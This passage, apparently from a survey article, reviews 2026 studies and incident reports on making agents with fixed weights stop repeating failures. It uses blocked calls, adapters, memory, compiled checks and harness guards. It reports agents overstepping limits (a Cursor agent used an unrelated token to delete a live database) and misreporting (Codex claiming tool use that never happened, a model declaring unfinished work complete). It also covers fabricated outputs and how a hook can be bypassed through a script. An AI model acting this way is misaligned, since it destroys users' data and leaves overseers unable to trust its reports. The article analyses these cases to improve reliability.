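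Deleting the failed step led to by far the most repetition, with repeats making up 80% of failed actions. This is close to the maximum of 83%, which occurs when a run fails at its first step and stays stuck, giving five repeats among six failed actions. Keeping the failure in the context therefore reduced repetition compared with deleting it, despite the copying. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so it will write the same call again after a rollback unless the harness also changes the context. At higher temperatures, random sampling adds some variation.

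### Blocking the call as the model writes it

The block works on the model's output one token at a time:

1. After a failed call, the harness stores the call's tokens.
2. While the model writes its next call, the software compares the latest tokens with all but the last token of each stored call.
3. If they match, the software sets the probability of that last token to zero, and the model has to continue in some other way.

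The block applies to the last token because a corrected call often starts with the same tokens as the failed one. If `refund(318, 55)` has failed, the model must still be able to write `refund(318, 40)`.

The block should therefore eliminate exact repeats, so a fall in their number doesn't show that the agent makes better decisions. The model could get around the block by adding a space or changing the order of the arguments. To catch this, Gumaan also counted repeats after parsing each call and sorting its arguments, and found no additional repeats. The 8% that remained came from three runs in which the repeated text wasn't a valid call, for example because it lacked a closing bracket. Text can repeat despite the block because the same visible text can consist of different tokens, or because a length limit can cut it off before the blocked token.

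The block didn't change the success rate. In 18% of its actions, this model wrote prose where the harness required a call, and preventing repeats doesn't fix that. An agent can stop repeating itself without completing more tasks, which is a good reason to report recurrence and task success separately.

A rule against repeating failed calls can also be wrong, because a call that failed from a temporary error should be retried. Blocking a repeated call while the model is writing it requires an open model, as do Agent-C's checks on half-written calls. With a closed model, a harness could deny the repeated call before it runs, but it would then need another model request.

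Larger models may need these measures less. Within each model family that Gumaan tested, the copying effect was weaker in the larger model. A straight line fitted to the six results reaches zero at 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan declines to use it as a prediction. In Woo and colleagues' tests, removing the failed call made Llama-3.3-70B much worse at stopping after permanent errors, so replacing the call with a description isn't a safe default for larger models.

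### The same task on another day

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, tested whether repairs last when an agent meets the same task again. Their method, Self-Direction, has four steps:

1. The agent fails a task and reviews its own trajectory.
2. It writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead.
3. Software uses the examples to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Training takes about a minute and a half on a data-centre processor.
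4. The software stores the adapter together with the task description and loads it when a retry of the same or a similar task needs it.

The original weights stay fixed, but the adapter changes the model's output, so the agent isn't strictly frozen. The study is still useful because it measured how long repairs last and compared them with plain retrying.

Kansal and colleagues collected 185 failures by Qwen3.6-27B on three benchmarks: GAIA (questions that require web searches and file reading), Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Claw-Eval (office work with simulated email, calendars and business services). They then gave the agent each task three more times, allowing up to two full attempts each time. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

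| Benchmark | Method | Solved at the first encounter | Also at the second | Also at the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA (101 failures) | Plain retrying | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| | Self-Direction | 28 | 22 | 20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (44) | Plain retrying | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| | Self-Direction | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Claw-Eval (40) | Plain retrying | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| | Self-Direction | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| All (185) | Plain retrying | 42 | 22 | 18 |
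| | Self-Direction | 52 | 40 | 35 |

With Self-Direction, 76.9% of the first repairs (40 of 52) held at the second encounter and 67.3% held at the third. With plain retrying, 52.4% (22 of 42) held at the second and 42.9% at the third.

Plain retrying stores nothing, yet more than half of the failures it fixed stayed fixed at the second encounter. Some of the 185 failures were bad luck on tasks the agent can usually do.

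Most of Self-Direction's advantage comes from GAIA. On the other two benchmarks combined, 15 of 24 Self-Direction repairs held through the third encounter, compared with 11 of 20 for plain retrying, a difference that could be due to chance. The percentages also leave out tasks that were never repaired. With Self-Direction, the agent solved only 35 of the 185 originally failed tasks (18.9%) at all three encounters, compared with 18 (9.7%) with plain retrying.

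These numbers measure whether the task succeeded, not whether the original mistake came back. An agent could avoid the old mistake but fail for a new reason, which would count as a lost repair. It could also repeat the old mistake on its first attempt and succeed on its second, which would count as a lasting repair. In normal operation, Self-Direction is designed on the assumption that the failure will return. It gives every task to the unchanged model first and loads an adapter only after that attempt fails, so the software also needs a way to detect the failure.

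Written reflections did worse than adapters. On all 165 GAIA tasks, the agent solved 55.8% with Self-Direction's adapters and 45.5% with reflections in its context. With neither, it solved 49.7% at least once in three attempts, though it may have had fewer attempts with reflections. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of AgentTether, an agent's own reflection was also almost no better than a blind retry.

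### Similar failures on related tasks

Engineers most want to know whether a correction carries over to new tasks, but it is hard to decide when failures on two different tasks are the same. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a Vietnamese tutoring system, uses software to decide. The researchers ran an agent on 500 financial calculations while it built up a playbook, a list of written lessons that goes into the context. The agent failed 142 of the calculations. For each failure, the researchers used a language model to turn a description of the error and a diagnosis of its cause into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They counted two failures as related if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, exceeded 0.8.

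By this criterion, 115 of the 142 failures (81.0%) had at least one related failure later. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that related errors kept returning even though the agent was adapting.

The 81% is less informative than it looks. An early failure has more than a hundred later ones to match, so even a low rate of accidental matches can produce a high percentage. If any two failures had a 3.7% chance of passing the threshold, whatever their causes, about 81% would have at least one later match. The paper doesn't report how often unrelated failures match. Accidental matches are quite likely, because all the descriptions concern the same kind of financial task and probably share much of their vocabulary.

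But chance doesn't explain the whole pattern. If matches were spread evenly at that rate, about a fifth of the failures would have five or more later relatives, but 51.4% did, and 12.0% had at least twenty. The failures do form groups, but the members of a group might share a mistake, a type of question or just a stock phrase. In the bookshop, "refunded the order total instead of the item price" and "refunded the item price without the discount" would probably get similar embeddings, yet they need different guards. People would have to read a sample of pairs on both sides of the threshold to find out how often it separates such cases.

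The measure also leaves out successes. If the agent fell into a certain trap in 20 of 50 encounters before a lesson entered the playbook, and in 2 of 50 afterwards, the lesson would have worked very well. Yet every failure except the last would still have a later relative. Comparing the failure rates before and after the lesson would show the improvement.

Kansal and colleagues' transfer test avoids this problem by measuring success on new tasks. They trained 28 adapters on failures from GAIA's easiest level and used them on 86 harder tasks. The agent solved 35 tasks on its first attempt. Retrying with the adapters raised the total to 44, while a plain retry raised it to 37, so the adapters seem to have helped solve about seven more tasks. Part of this gain may come from an extra attempt, since Self-Direction normally gives the unchanged model one more try when an adapter fails.

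### Remembering a correction and enforcing it

Engineers can store a correction for a frozen agent as text for its context or as a check that the harness runs. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) keeps accepted code-review comments as written rules. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) derives executable constraints from such instruction files. Agents sometimes ignore written rules, as DAPLab complains in *vibe coding needs policy enforcement* (2026), so developers have reason to want more than text.

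Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Better at Working With You*, compare the two approaches directly. One of their examples is a user who tells a coding agent to delete its debug files before it stops. In a later session, the agent retrieves this correction from memory and leaves the files behind anyway. Their system, TRACE, turns such corrections into checks. A blog post, *TRACE and the Correction-to-Enforcement Pipeline*, describes the process:

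1. A language model scans the user's messages for lasting corrections, as opposed to requests that apply only once.
2. The software turns each correction into a rule with a condition for when it applies. It merges the rule with similar ones and switches off older rules that contradict it.
3. It compiles the rule into a test of whether it applies to the current task, an instruction for the context, and a verifier that runs at a set event, such as a tool call or the end of the task.

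These parts closely resemble the eligibility, action and predicate in Agarwal and Jain's rules, except that software writes them from a user's complaint. The debug-file rule has the form ¬stop W clean, a safety property that a harness can enforce by checking for the files before it accepts the final report. TRACE can't enforce every rule this way, and for subjective preferences it only reminds the agent.

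The blog reports results from two tests. The table gives the share of preference checks that agents violated.

| Help for the agent | 19 tasks with 29 checks | ClawArena, in-distribution | ClawArena, out-of-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mem0 (a memory system) | 57.5% | 74.3% | 68.0% |
| ReMe-Light (another memory system) | not reported | 50.0% | 94.0% |
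| All rules in the prompt | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| TRACE's compiled checks | 29.9% | 37.6% | 2.0% |

The 57.5% and 2.0% figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. The 57.5%, which also appears in the paper's abstract, is the share of all applicable checks that agents violated while using Mem0 in a test with six models. Those checks include some for which Mem0 may not have supplied the right correction, so the figure is not the violation rate after successful retrieval, as the blog describes it. The 45.0% violation rate with every rule in the prompt is better evidence that agents ignore rules they have been given. Compiled checks reduced that rate to 29.9%.

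The fall from 100% to 2.0% was measured on ClawArena tasks outside the range the system was built around. A starting rate of exactly 100% suggests that the test contains only preferences an agent wouldn't follow unprompted, so the fall doesn't apply to a typical mix of preferences. On in-distribution tasks, TRACE still had a violation rate of 37.6%, not far below ReMe-Light's 50.0%. It's odd that TRACE did so much better on unfamiliar tasks, and the blog doesn't explain why. Those tasks may have involved rules that are easier for software to check.

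Neither test in the blog includes a sham guard, so some of the improvement may come from the extra turns agents get when a verifier rejects their work. The tests also don't measure whether agents completed the task.

### The best case for memory

The strongest evidence for written lessons comes from *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at IBM, which uses the system in its own products. They ran agents on the training tasks of AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, and had the same model write one to three short lessons after each run. They merged duplicate lessons into guidelines and recorded how many lessons each guideline came from. They then put the guidelines into the agent's context for 168 test tasks that were not used to write them.

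| Model | Tasks completed without memory | With all its guidelines | Number of guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 191 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 199 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 16 more tasks with its guidelines, and gpt-oss-120b completed 19 more. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, because roughly 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between identical DeepSeek runs even though the total barely changed. These two gains are well above that threshold, while the other three are at or below it. So guidelines in the context can prevent failures on related tasks, even when nothing enforces them.

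Much of the value came from lessons that only one run had produced. Compressing DeepSeek's memory into twelve general rules cut the gain from 9.5 points to 2.9. An engineer is unlikely to write a separate check for each of 144 one-off lessons, so memory can cover far more situations than a set of guards can. But the full memory increased token use per task by 78%. For gpt-oss-120b, selecting about 29 guidelines per task worked better than using all 199 (55.4% against 51.2%), although the researchers chose that setting using the test tasks.

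In one of their examples, an assistant that files expense claims tried to submit a receipt in an unsupported image format and had to submit the claim twice. The system stored a guideline to convert such receipts first. In a later task with another employee and another unsupported format, the assistant converted the receipt and submitted the claim once. The guideline may have prevented the failure from recurring, but one case can't rule out that the assistant would have converted the receipt without it.

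### When the stored lesson is wrong

The number of lessons behind each guideline measures how often agents reached the same conclusion, and many agents can reach the same wrong one. Several of Jayaram and colleagues' runs produced a lesson telling the agent to read long lists from an app page by page until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. On a task it had passed without memory, the agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items per page by default. Because five is fewer than 20, the agent stopped after the first page and missed the remaining items.

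The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand to tell the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page comes back empty. The task then passed again. Completion of the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a gain of about four tasks, which is within their own range for noise. Their system cannot detect when a guideline is wrong or out of date, and they advise against running such a memory unattended.

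A playbook can also fail because it grows too large. Nguyen and colleagues tested an agent that could add lessons but never change or delete them. Its accuracy at labelling financial text peaked at 56.95% after 150 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the playbook had 919 entries and accuracy had fallen to 6.85%. The agent gave no recognisable final answer in 71.8% of cases. When the researchers let the software revise, merge and delete entries and consult earlier failures, accuracy on the financial calculations rose from 70.0% to 80.5%. This compares two kinds of memory, so it doesn't show how much either improves on having none. These later experiments used a model with four billion parameters, and larger models may cope better with a long playbook.

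Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe error reproduction, in which a deleted error could return. A faulty rule influences a run, and the harness stores the trajectory. A model later draws lessons from that trajectory and writes the same rule again. To reduce this, they keep the trajectories but write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. The table compares this method with storing the guidance for later tasks, using ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

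| Model and benchmark | Standard agent without memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance was better in all four cases, but the paper's title overstates the harm. Compared with no memory, stored guidance still helped Qwen3-Coder-Next a good deal and left Llama-4-Scout's performance roughly unchanged. The evidence for error reproduction is also indirect. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found that problematic rules were associated with problematic earlier ones, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish the cause. Stored guidance might do worse because it fits the current task less well than fresh guidance.

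These errors are also a problem for enforcement, because an agent may ignore a bad guideline but can't ignore a check that blocks its tool call. If TRACE wrongly compiled a complaint about debug files into a rule that every log file must be deleted, the agent might have to delete a log the user needs before it could finish. An engineer who turns a stored lesson into a guard therefore has to test it on runs that were going well, as Agarwal and Jain did when they screened their rules.

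### Prohibitions that fade during a long run

Even a correct rule may lose its effect as the context grows. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, another single-author paper, tested this in simulated debugging sessions. At the second turn, the model read a file of formatting rules, with three requirements (such as including an incident number in every response) and five prohibitions (such as never using bullet points). Between the 5th and the 25th turn, the model received a request for a detailed report, which software checked against the rules.

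Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but the model included the required incident number every time. Two of the other three models for which Gamage had detailed results also broke prohibitions significantly more often than requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout. The number of tokens in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns made almost no difference once Gamage accounted for context length. Repeating the rules restored compliance if it had not already dropped too far.

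Gamage tested only formatting rules, and a request for a detailed report encourages bullet points. Agents might follow a ban on refunds above the item price more consistently, because breaking it has obvious consequences. Still, the result fits two others. The written ban in Gumaan's experiment had no clear effect on repeated calls, and the agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests of AgentTether increasingly departed from advice they had received at the start of a run.

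If the pattern holds for more serious rules, prompt text would be useful for requirements and guards for prohibitions. Gamage's models reliably did what the rules required but gradually stopped obeying prohibitions, which are the only rules Schneider's monitors can enforce. In the bookshop, an engineer might then put "give the order number in every email" in the prompt, where the model will probably follow it, and have the harness block any refund above the price of the damaged item.

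## Reports from systems in daily use

Agents in daily use may run for months with nobody checking most of what they do, whereas a benchmark ends after a fixed number of runs and a verifier scores each one. Reports from systems in daily use describe failures that went unnoticed for weeks, failures nobody had thought to test for, and guards that stopped working without anyone realising. But the reports have no control group, the people who classified the failures had usually built the system, and most of the reports don't count the runs that went well. They can therefore show that a failure happened, but they seldom show how common it is and can't show how much a guard reduced it.

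### A database deleted in one request

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

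1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
3. The token also allowed every other operation at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS, including deletion.
4. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume. Railway's software did so at once, without asking for confirmation.
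5. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared with it.

The next morning, rental firms had no record of some of the customers who came to collect cars.

The agent's instructions apparently banned guessing and any destructive git commands that the user hadn't requested. This wording comes from what the agent itself wrote later, which Crane says is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and the project's rules. Read literally, the second ban covers git, a program that manages versions of code, but not requests to a hosting company. Software can't check whether an agent is "guessing". Nothing technical enforced either rule, and Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Techzine draws the same conclusion in its report on the case.

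When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This text, which Crane and the press called a confession, isn't evidence of the cause. The model generated it afterwards, in reply to a request for an explanation and apparently with the rules still in its context, and could have written much the same whatever had led to the deletion. The command, the token's permissions and the missing confirmation step are better evidence.

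Railway gave its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but that the option wasn't obvious when creating one. Volumes deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests. Earlier reports had described some of the data as lost, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms that Railway recovered the data.

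Both measures work regardless of what text is in the agent's context. A narrower token would have made Railway refuse the request, and the delay allows a rollback after a bad request. A hook that searched commands for `volumeDelete` would have been weaker, because an agent can bypass it by putting the request in a script, as it could with the SQLite guard described earlier.

Railway's delay applies only to the deletion of a whole volume. Another customer accidentally deleted a schema, a group of tables inside a live database, and asked for the same kind of recovery. Someone replied in the support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, that the two cases were very different because of this limit. An agent with access to the database could still delete a schema.

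### Written bans and automatic reminders

The PocketOS report describes a single event, but an agent at Amazon repeatedly broke the same written rule. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which agents ran more than 220 machine-learning experiments for book recommendations. In each experiment, the agent changed a training program or its settings, trained a model and kept the change if the score improved.

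One of Chandran and colleagues' two systems had a file of instructions and earlier findings, which a researcher updated between runs. The file included the finding that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) causes overfitting, and an instruction not to test this again. The agent re-tested it at least six times. Chandran and colleagues think the file made such repeats less frequent, but don't report how often repeats happened without it.

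Software can read the number of epochs, so a few lines of code could have rejected the experiment before it started. But a permanent block might be wrong, since a setting that fails with one model design may work with another. A person would therefore need to be able to lift the block.

In the other system, each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. Originally, a second model reviewed the agent's program and described any problems for the agent to fix. In one series of experiments, the reviewer returned malformed output 14 times in a row, and the agent put the same forbidden file operation back six times before any training finished. The researchers replaced the reviewer with a "Code Fixer", a model that rewrites the program before it runs. On its first use, it corrected 14 bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight processors idle for over ten hours.

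The change may have worked better because the agent no longer had to act on advice. The system's best score rose from 4.17% to 5.48% in the phase that introduced the Code Fixer, and later to 6.90% with another model that suggested new directions. The effect of the change on these results is unclear because each phase also added experiments, which Chandran and colleagues accept may explain part of the gain.

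The systems checked programs in advance only where a failed experiment would waste a lot of time. In the system with shorter experiments, which took less than an hour, the software let bad changes run and then reversed them. In that system, 11 experiments in a row failed at the same ten-minute time limit before a person stepped in. A guard that paused after a few identical errors would have prevented most of these failures. Chandran and colleagues count about 65% of this system's more than 150 experiments as productive, and attribute the rest to infrastructure failures, repeated tests and marginal changes.

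Del Puerto (2026), who runs a civil engineering firm in Paraguay, tried to turn repeated corrections into automatic checks. He catalogued about 163 findings from project logs and chatbot memories, including 37 repeated errors and 55 corrections that held. Yes-or-no rules, such as a ban on copying a reference document word for word, held more than 80% of the time. Rules that set a balance, such as 70% of one style and 30% of another, held less than 40% of the time. In one project, errors covered by about 67 numbered rules almost never came back, while errors he had corrected only in conversation almost always did.

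These figures fit the view that a rule works better when someone can test whether the agent has followed it. However, they are one operator's approximations, and each numbered rule was stored in three places, including a checklist the agent had to consult. It's therefore unclear how much the form of the rule mattered.

Del Puerto first wrote five checks that the model was supposed to look up before each task. He saw that this depended on the model deciding to look, which was the problem he was trying to solve. He then added four hooks to Claude Code. One loads a summary of the rules at the start of a session, two add reminders when the agent writes certain files, and one adds a reminder when the agent hands work to another agent.

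The last hook came from a failure during the cataloguing. The model had declared the job complete without processing one source file. When Del Puerto asked why, the model read the file and found 21 more entries, about 13% of the final total.

All four hooks warn rather than block, because Del Puerto feared that a false block would stop real work. They give the agent instructions at fixed moments, which it can still ignore. TRACE, by comparison, also compiles corrections into tests of the agent's work. The file reminders probably reach the model only after the file has been written, like other text that Claude Code hooks add. The agent can still correct a document at that point, but a reminder that late wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database. Del Puerto confirmed that the hooks fire but has no results yet on whether the errors recur less often.

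### An error message that became news

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. It answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, and about 40 scheduled jobs collect material, write summaries and send them to the user. Wu, an independent researcher, built and operates the system with help from Claude.

Twenty-two incidents between 9 April and 2 June met Wu's conditions: the failure reached the live system, the automatic indicators showed no problem for some time, and the operators wrote a full analysis of the cause. The periods in which the indicators showed no problem lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

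In one incident, a technical error became a false news analysis:

1. A job that looks for connections between the user's notes collected text containing an invalid character.
2. The character interrupted the software while it was writing a request to a language model, so it sent only part of the request.
3. The receiving program rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function printed this message to the channel that normally carries results. The next program stored it in the cache as if it were a summary of the notes.
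5. A model that was supposed to find themes in the summaries received the error messages instead. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models).
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

Annotators could see the failures in MAST in the task records, but here each program appeared to have run correctly. The most important repair added `>&2` to a logging command to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel. A guard could also have rejected cached summaries that contained an HTTP error, much as Dubey's contract check rejects tool results of the wrong form.

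Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Quirks of the environment | 1 | The live machine lacked a standard timeout command, so a protective wrapper reported every tool as unavailable |
| B. Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program identified fields by line number, and when the model omitted a line, all later fields shifted |
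| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Three programs passed on an exhausted quota, and the final alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| D. Fabrication from polluted context | 4 | The error message became a platform crisis |
| E. Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu considers class D specific to language models, but in one of its four incidents, ordinary code produced the false output. When a call to a model failed, the code filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it.

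In another class D incident, the system stored a technical alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied as though the user had asked it to deal with the alert, and gave made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. The system now removes alerts before passing the history to the model.

The classification is less reliable than MAST's because Wu and Claude did it without independent annotators. Claude also helped write the incident analyses and drafted the paper. Wu discloses this and has published the incident records, so others could reclassify them.

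The user discovered about 70% of the failures, usually by noticing something odd in a message, though this is a rough estimate from one unusually attentive user. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because the sample includes only silent incidents, and a failure caught by a test would never have become one. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the assistant's output as a user would, and reports that this still finds more problems than the automatic checks do.

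### An audit of fifteen incidents

Midway through the study, the operators examined the first 15 incidents. For each one, they asked whether the checks in place at the time could have caught it and whether the guards added afterwards would block the same kind of failure.

| Operators' assessment | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Existing checks would have fully caught it | 0 of 15 |
| Existing checks would have given a partial warning | 2 of 15 |
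| Later guards block at least half of that kind of failure | 13 of 15 |

The zero partly reflects how the sample was selected, because a failure that the checks had fully caught would not have stayed silent. A more informative finding is that no existing check covered the type of problem in 12 of the 15 cases, so more checks of the same types would not have helped.

Wu describes the 13 as a regression-blocking rate of 87%. But this figure reflects the operators' own judgement of guards they had written, not a count of failures the guards blocked. A useless guard would appear to work if the conditions that caused the original failure never came up again.

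Some stronger evidence comes from 16 deliberate attempts to break the system, ten based on known incidents and six on suspected gaps. The guards caught all 16, but only after the operators added more guards for the gaps the exercise exposed. This shows that the guards can detect those faults, but it is little evidence of how they would handle new ones.

### From a single fix to an automatic scanner

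Wu found that fixing a bug in one place often left the same mistake elsewhere. In one case, the operators fixed a script that used a Python module without importing it. Two days later, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight other scripts. Each script was designed to continue if a check crashed, so all eight skipped the new check without reporting a problem.

Wu's answer is to take a repair through three stages. In the incident with the false news analysis, they would look like this:

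1. **Single fix:** send this function's diagnostic messages to the error channel.
2. **General rule:** no program may mix diagnostic messages with its results.
3. **Automatic scanner:** search all the code for violations of that rule, both when it changes and once a day.

The study ended with 23 general rules and 14 scanners. Wu reports no recurrences for any rule that had reached the third stage, and every recorded recurrence involved a lesson that had stopped at the first. This is encouraging, but the study lasted only eight weeks, so some scanners had little time to fail. Wu also doesn't report how often the mistakes would have occurred without the scanners.

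The scanners mostly examine the code around the model, not what the model does during a run. They might stop a programmer from sending error messages into the cache again, but they can't stop an agent from refunding the wrong amount. Wu's results are therefore better evidence about maintaining a harness than about correcting an agent with fixed weights.

One guard intercepts tool calls in which the model tries to write to a control file. It was added after the agent wrote a note in `HEARTBEAT.md`, which the surrounding software treated as a control file. The file's contents switched on a mode in which the model answered with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. Another program removed that word from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies for 13 hours. The guard can detect such a write before the call runs, and it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

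Other changes affect only the model's prompt. Wu added warnings against invention and labels for the reliability of sources. Certain suspect patterns, such as long causal chains and claims of necessity, then became 53–92% less common in one job. The model's style changed, but false statements did not necessarily fall by a similar amount.

### Guards that tested nothing

Sixty-seven of the 827 checks in Wu's daily audit had been doing nothing for months. Their code was stored under one field name, but the program that ran them read another and got an empty string. Python runs an empty string without an error, so all 67 passed every time.

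The operators discovered this through a practice that Wu calls sabotage validation. Before relying on a new guard, they deliberately introduce the fault it should detect, confirm that the guard fires, and then undo the fault. One new check still passed with the fault in place, and while looking for the reason they found the other empty checks. Sabotage also exposed guards that searched the code for a required phrase and found it in their own source text.

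An engineer could test the bookshop's refund guard in a copy of the shop by proposing a €55 refund for the atlas. If the payment goes through, the guard isn't working. Repeating the test after each update would also catch a guard that the update had disabled, or a hook that now crashes and lets the payment through.

Guards can also cause new failures. Wu's system included a program that compared the official list of scheduled jobs with the actual schedule and corrected any differences. A mismatch in format led it to add a duplicate job three times. The operators then made audits read-only. Another helper, meant to retry failed commands, silently stopped twenty scripts midway. Wu now tries to remove an existing mechanism before adding a new guard. Incidents became less frequent in the following five weeks, but other changes could explain that.

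### Whether to repair the harness or the model

Bug reports give a broader view of where developers make repairs. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 32,373 reports about two open-source coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two open-source agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. After filtering for relevance and active discussion, they read 3,037 reports and found 255 in which a particular model output had led to a failure in the harness.

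The most common symptom was again a silent error, in 108 of the 255 reports. In one report, Codex claimed to have started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The harness had no record of these tool calls, and the user had never given Codex access to those tools. A guard that compared Codex's final report with the tool record could have detected the contradiction.

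The harness also affects what the user sees after the same kind of mistake. When a model passed an unexpected argument to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model so it could try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops.

Chen and colleagues then recorded whether developers had accepted a change to the harness or attributed the problem to the model. The table shows five of the eight behaviours.

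| Model behaviour | Reports | Accepted a harness change | Attributed to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 | 22 |
| Gave a tool an unexpected argument | 62 | 22 | 5 |
| Used the wrong message format | 49 | 18 | 5 |
| Claimed something that hadn't happened | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Named a tool or argument that didn't exist | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| All eight behaviours | 255 | 62 | 39 |

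Developers accepted harness changes most often for errors of form, which software can detect by checking a name against a list or an argument against a type. They accepted fewer for ignored instructions and false claims, which the harness usually can't distinguish from normal text. The accepted changes include rejecting an undefined file path before a tool runs and stopping Gemini-CLI when it repeats itself.

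Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers chose the reports. They included LangChain and CrewAI reports only if someone had linked a proposed code change, while reports about the other two projects could qualify through discussion alone. LangChain and CrewAI account for 39 of the 49 format errors but only 7 of the 67 ignored instructions, so the sampling favoured harness changes for format errors.

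Users and developers sometimes disagreed about whether to fix a failure in the harness or in the model. After Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file, the user suggested that the harness check the file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem had to be solved in the model. In another report, Codex wrote that it would continue working, although its turn had already ended. The user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, but a developer again recommended better training. Such a notice would tell the user that the agent had stopped, though it wouldn't make the agent finish its work.

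For 154 of the 255 reports, developers neither accepted a harness change nor blamed the model. Chen and colleagues don't track what happened after developers accepted a change, so the 62 accepted changes show what developers considered worth adding, not how often the failures came back.
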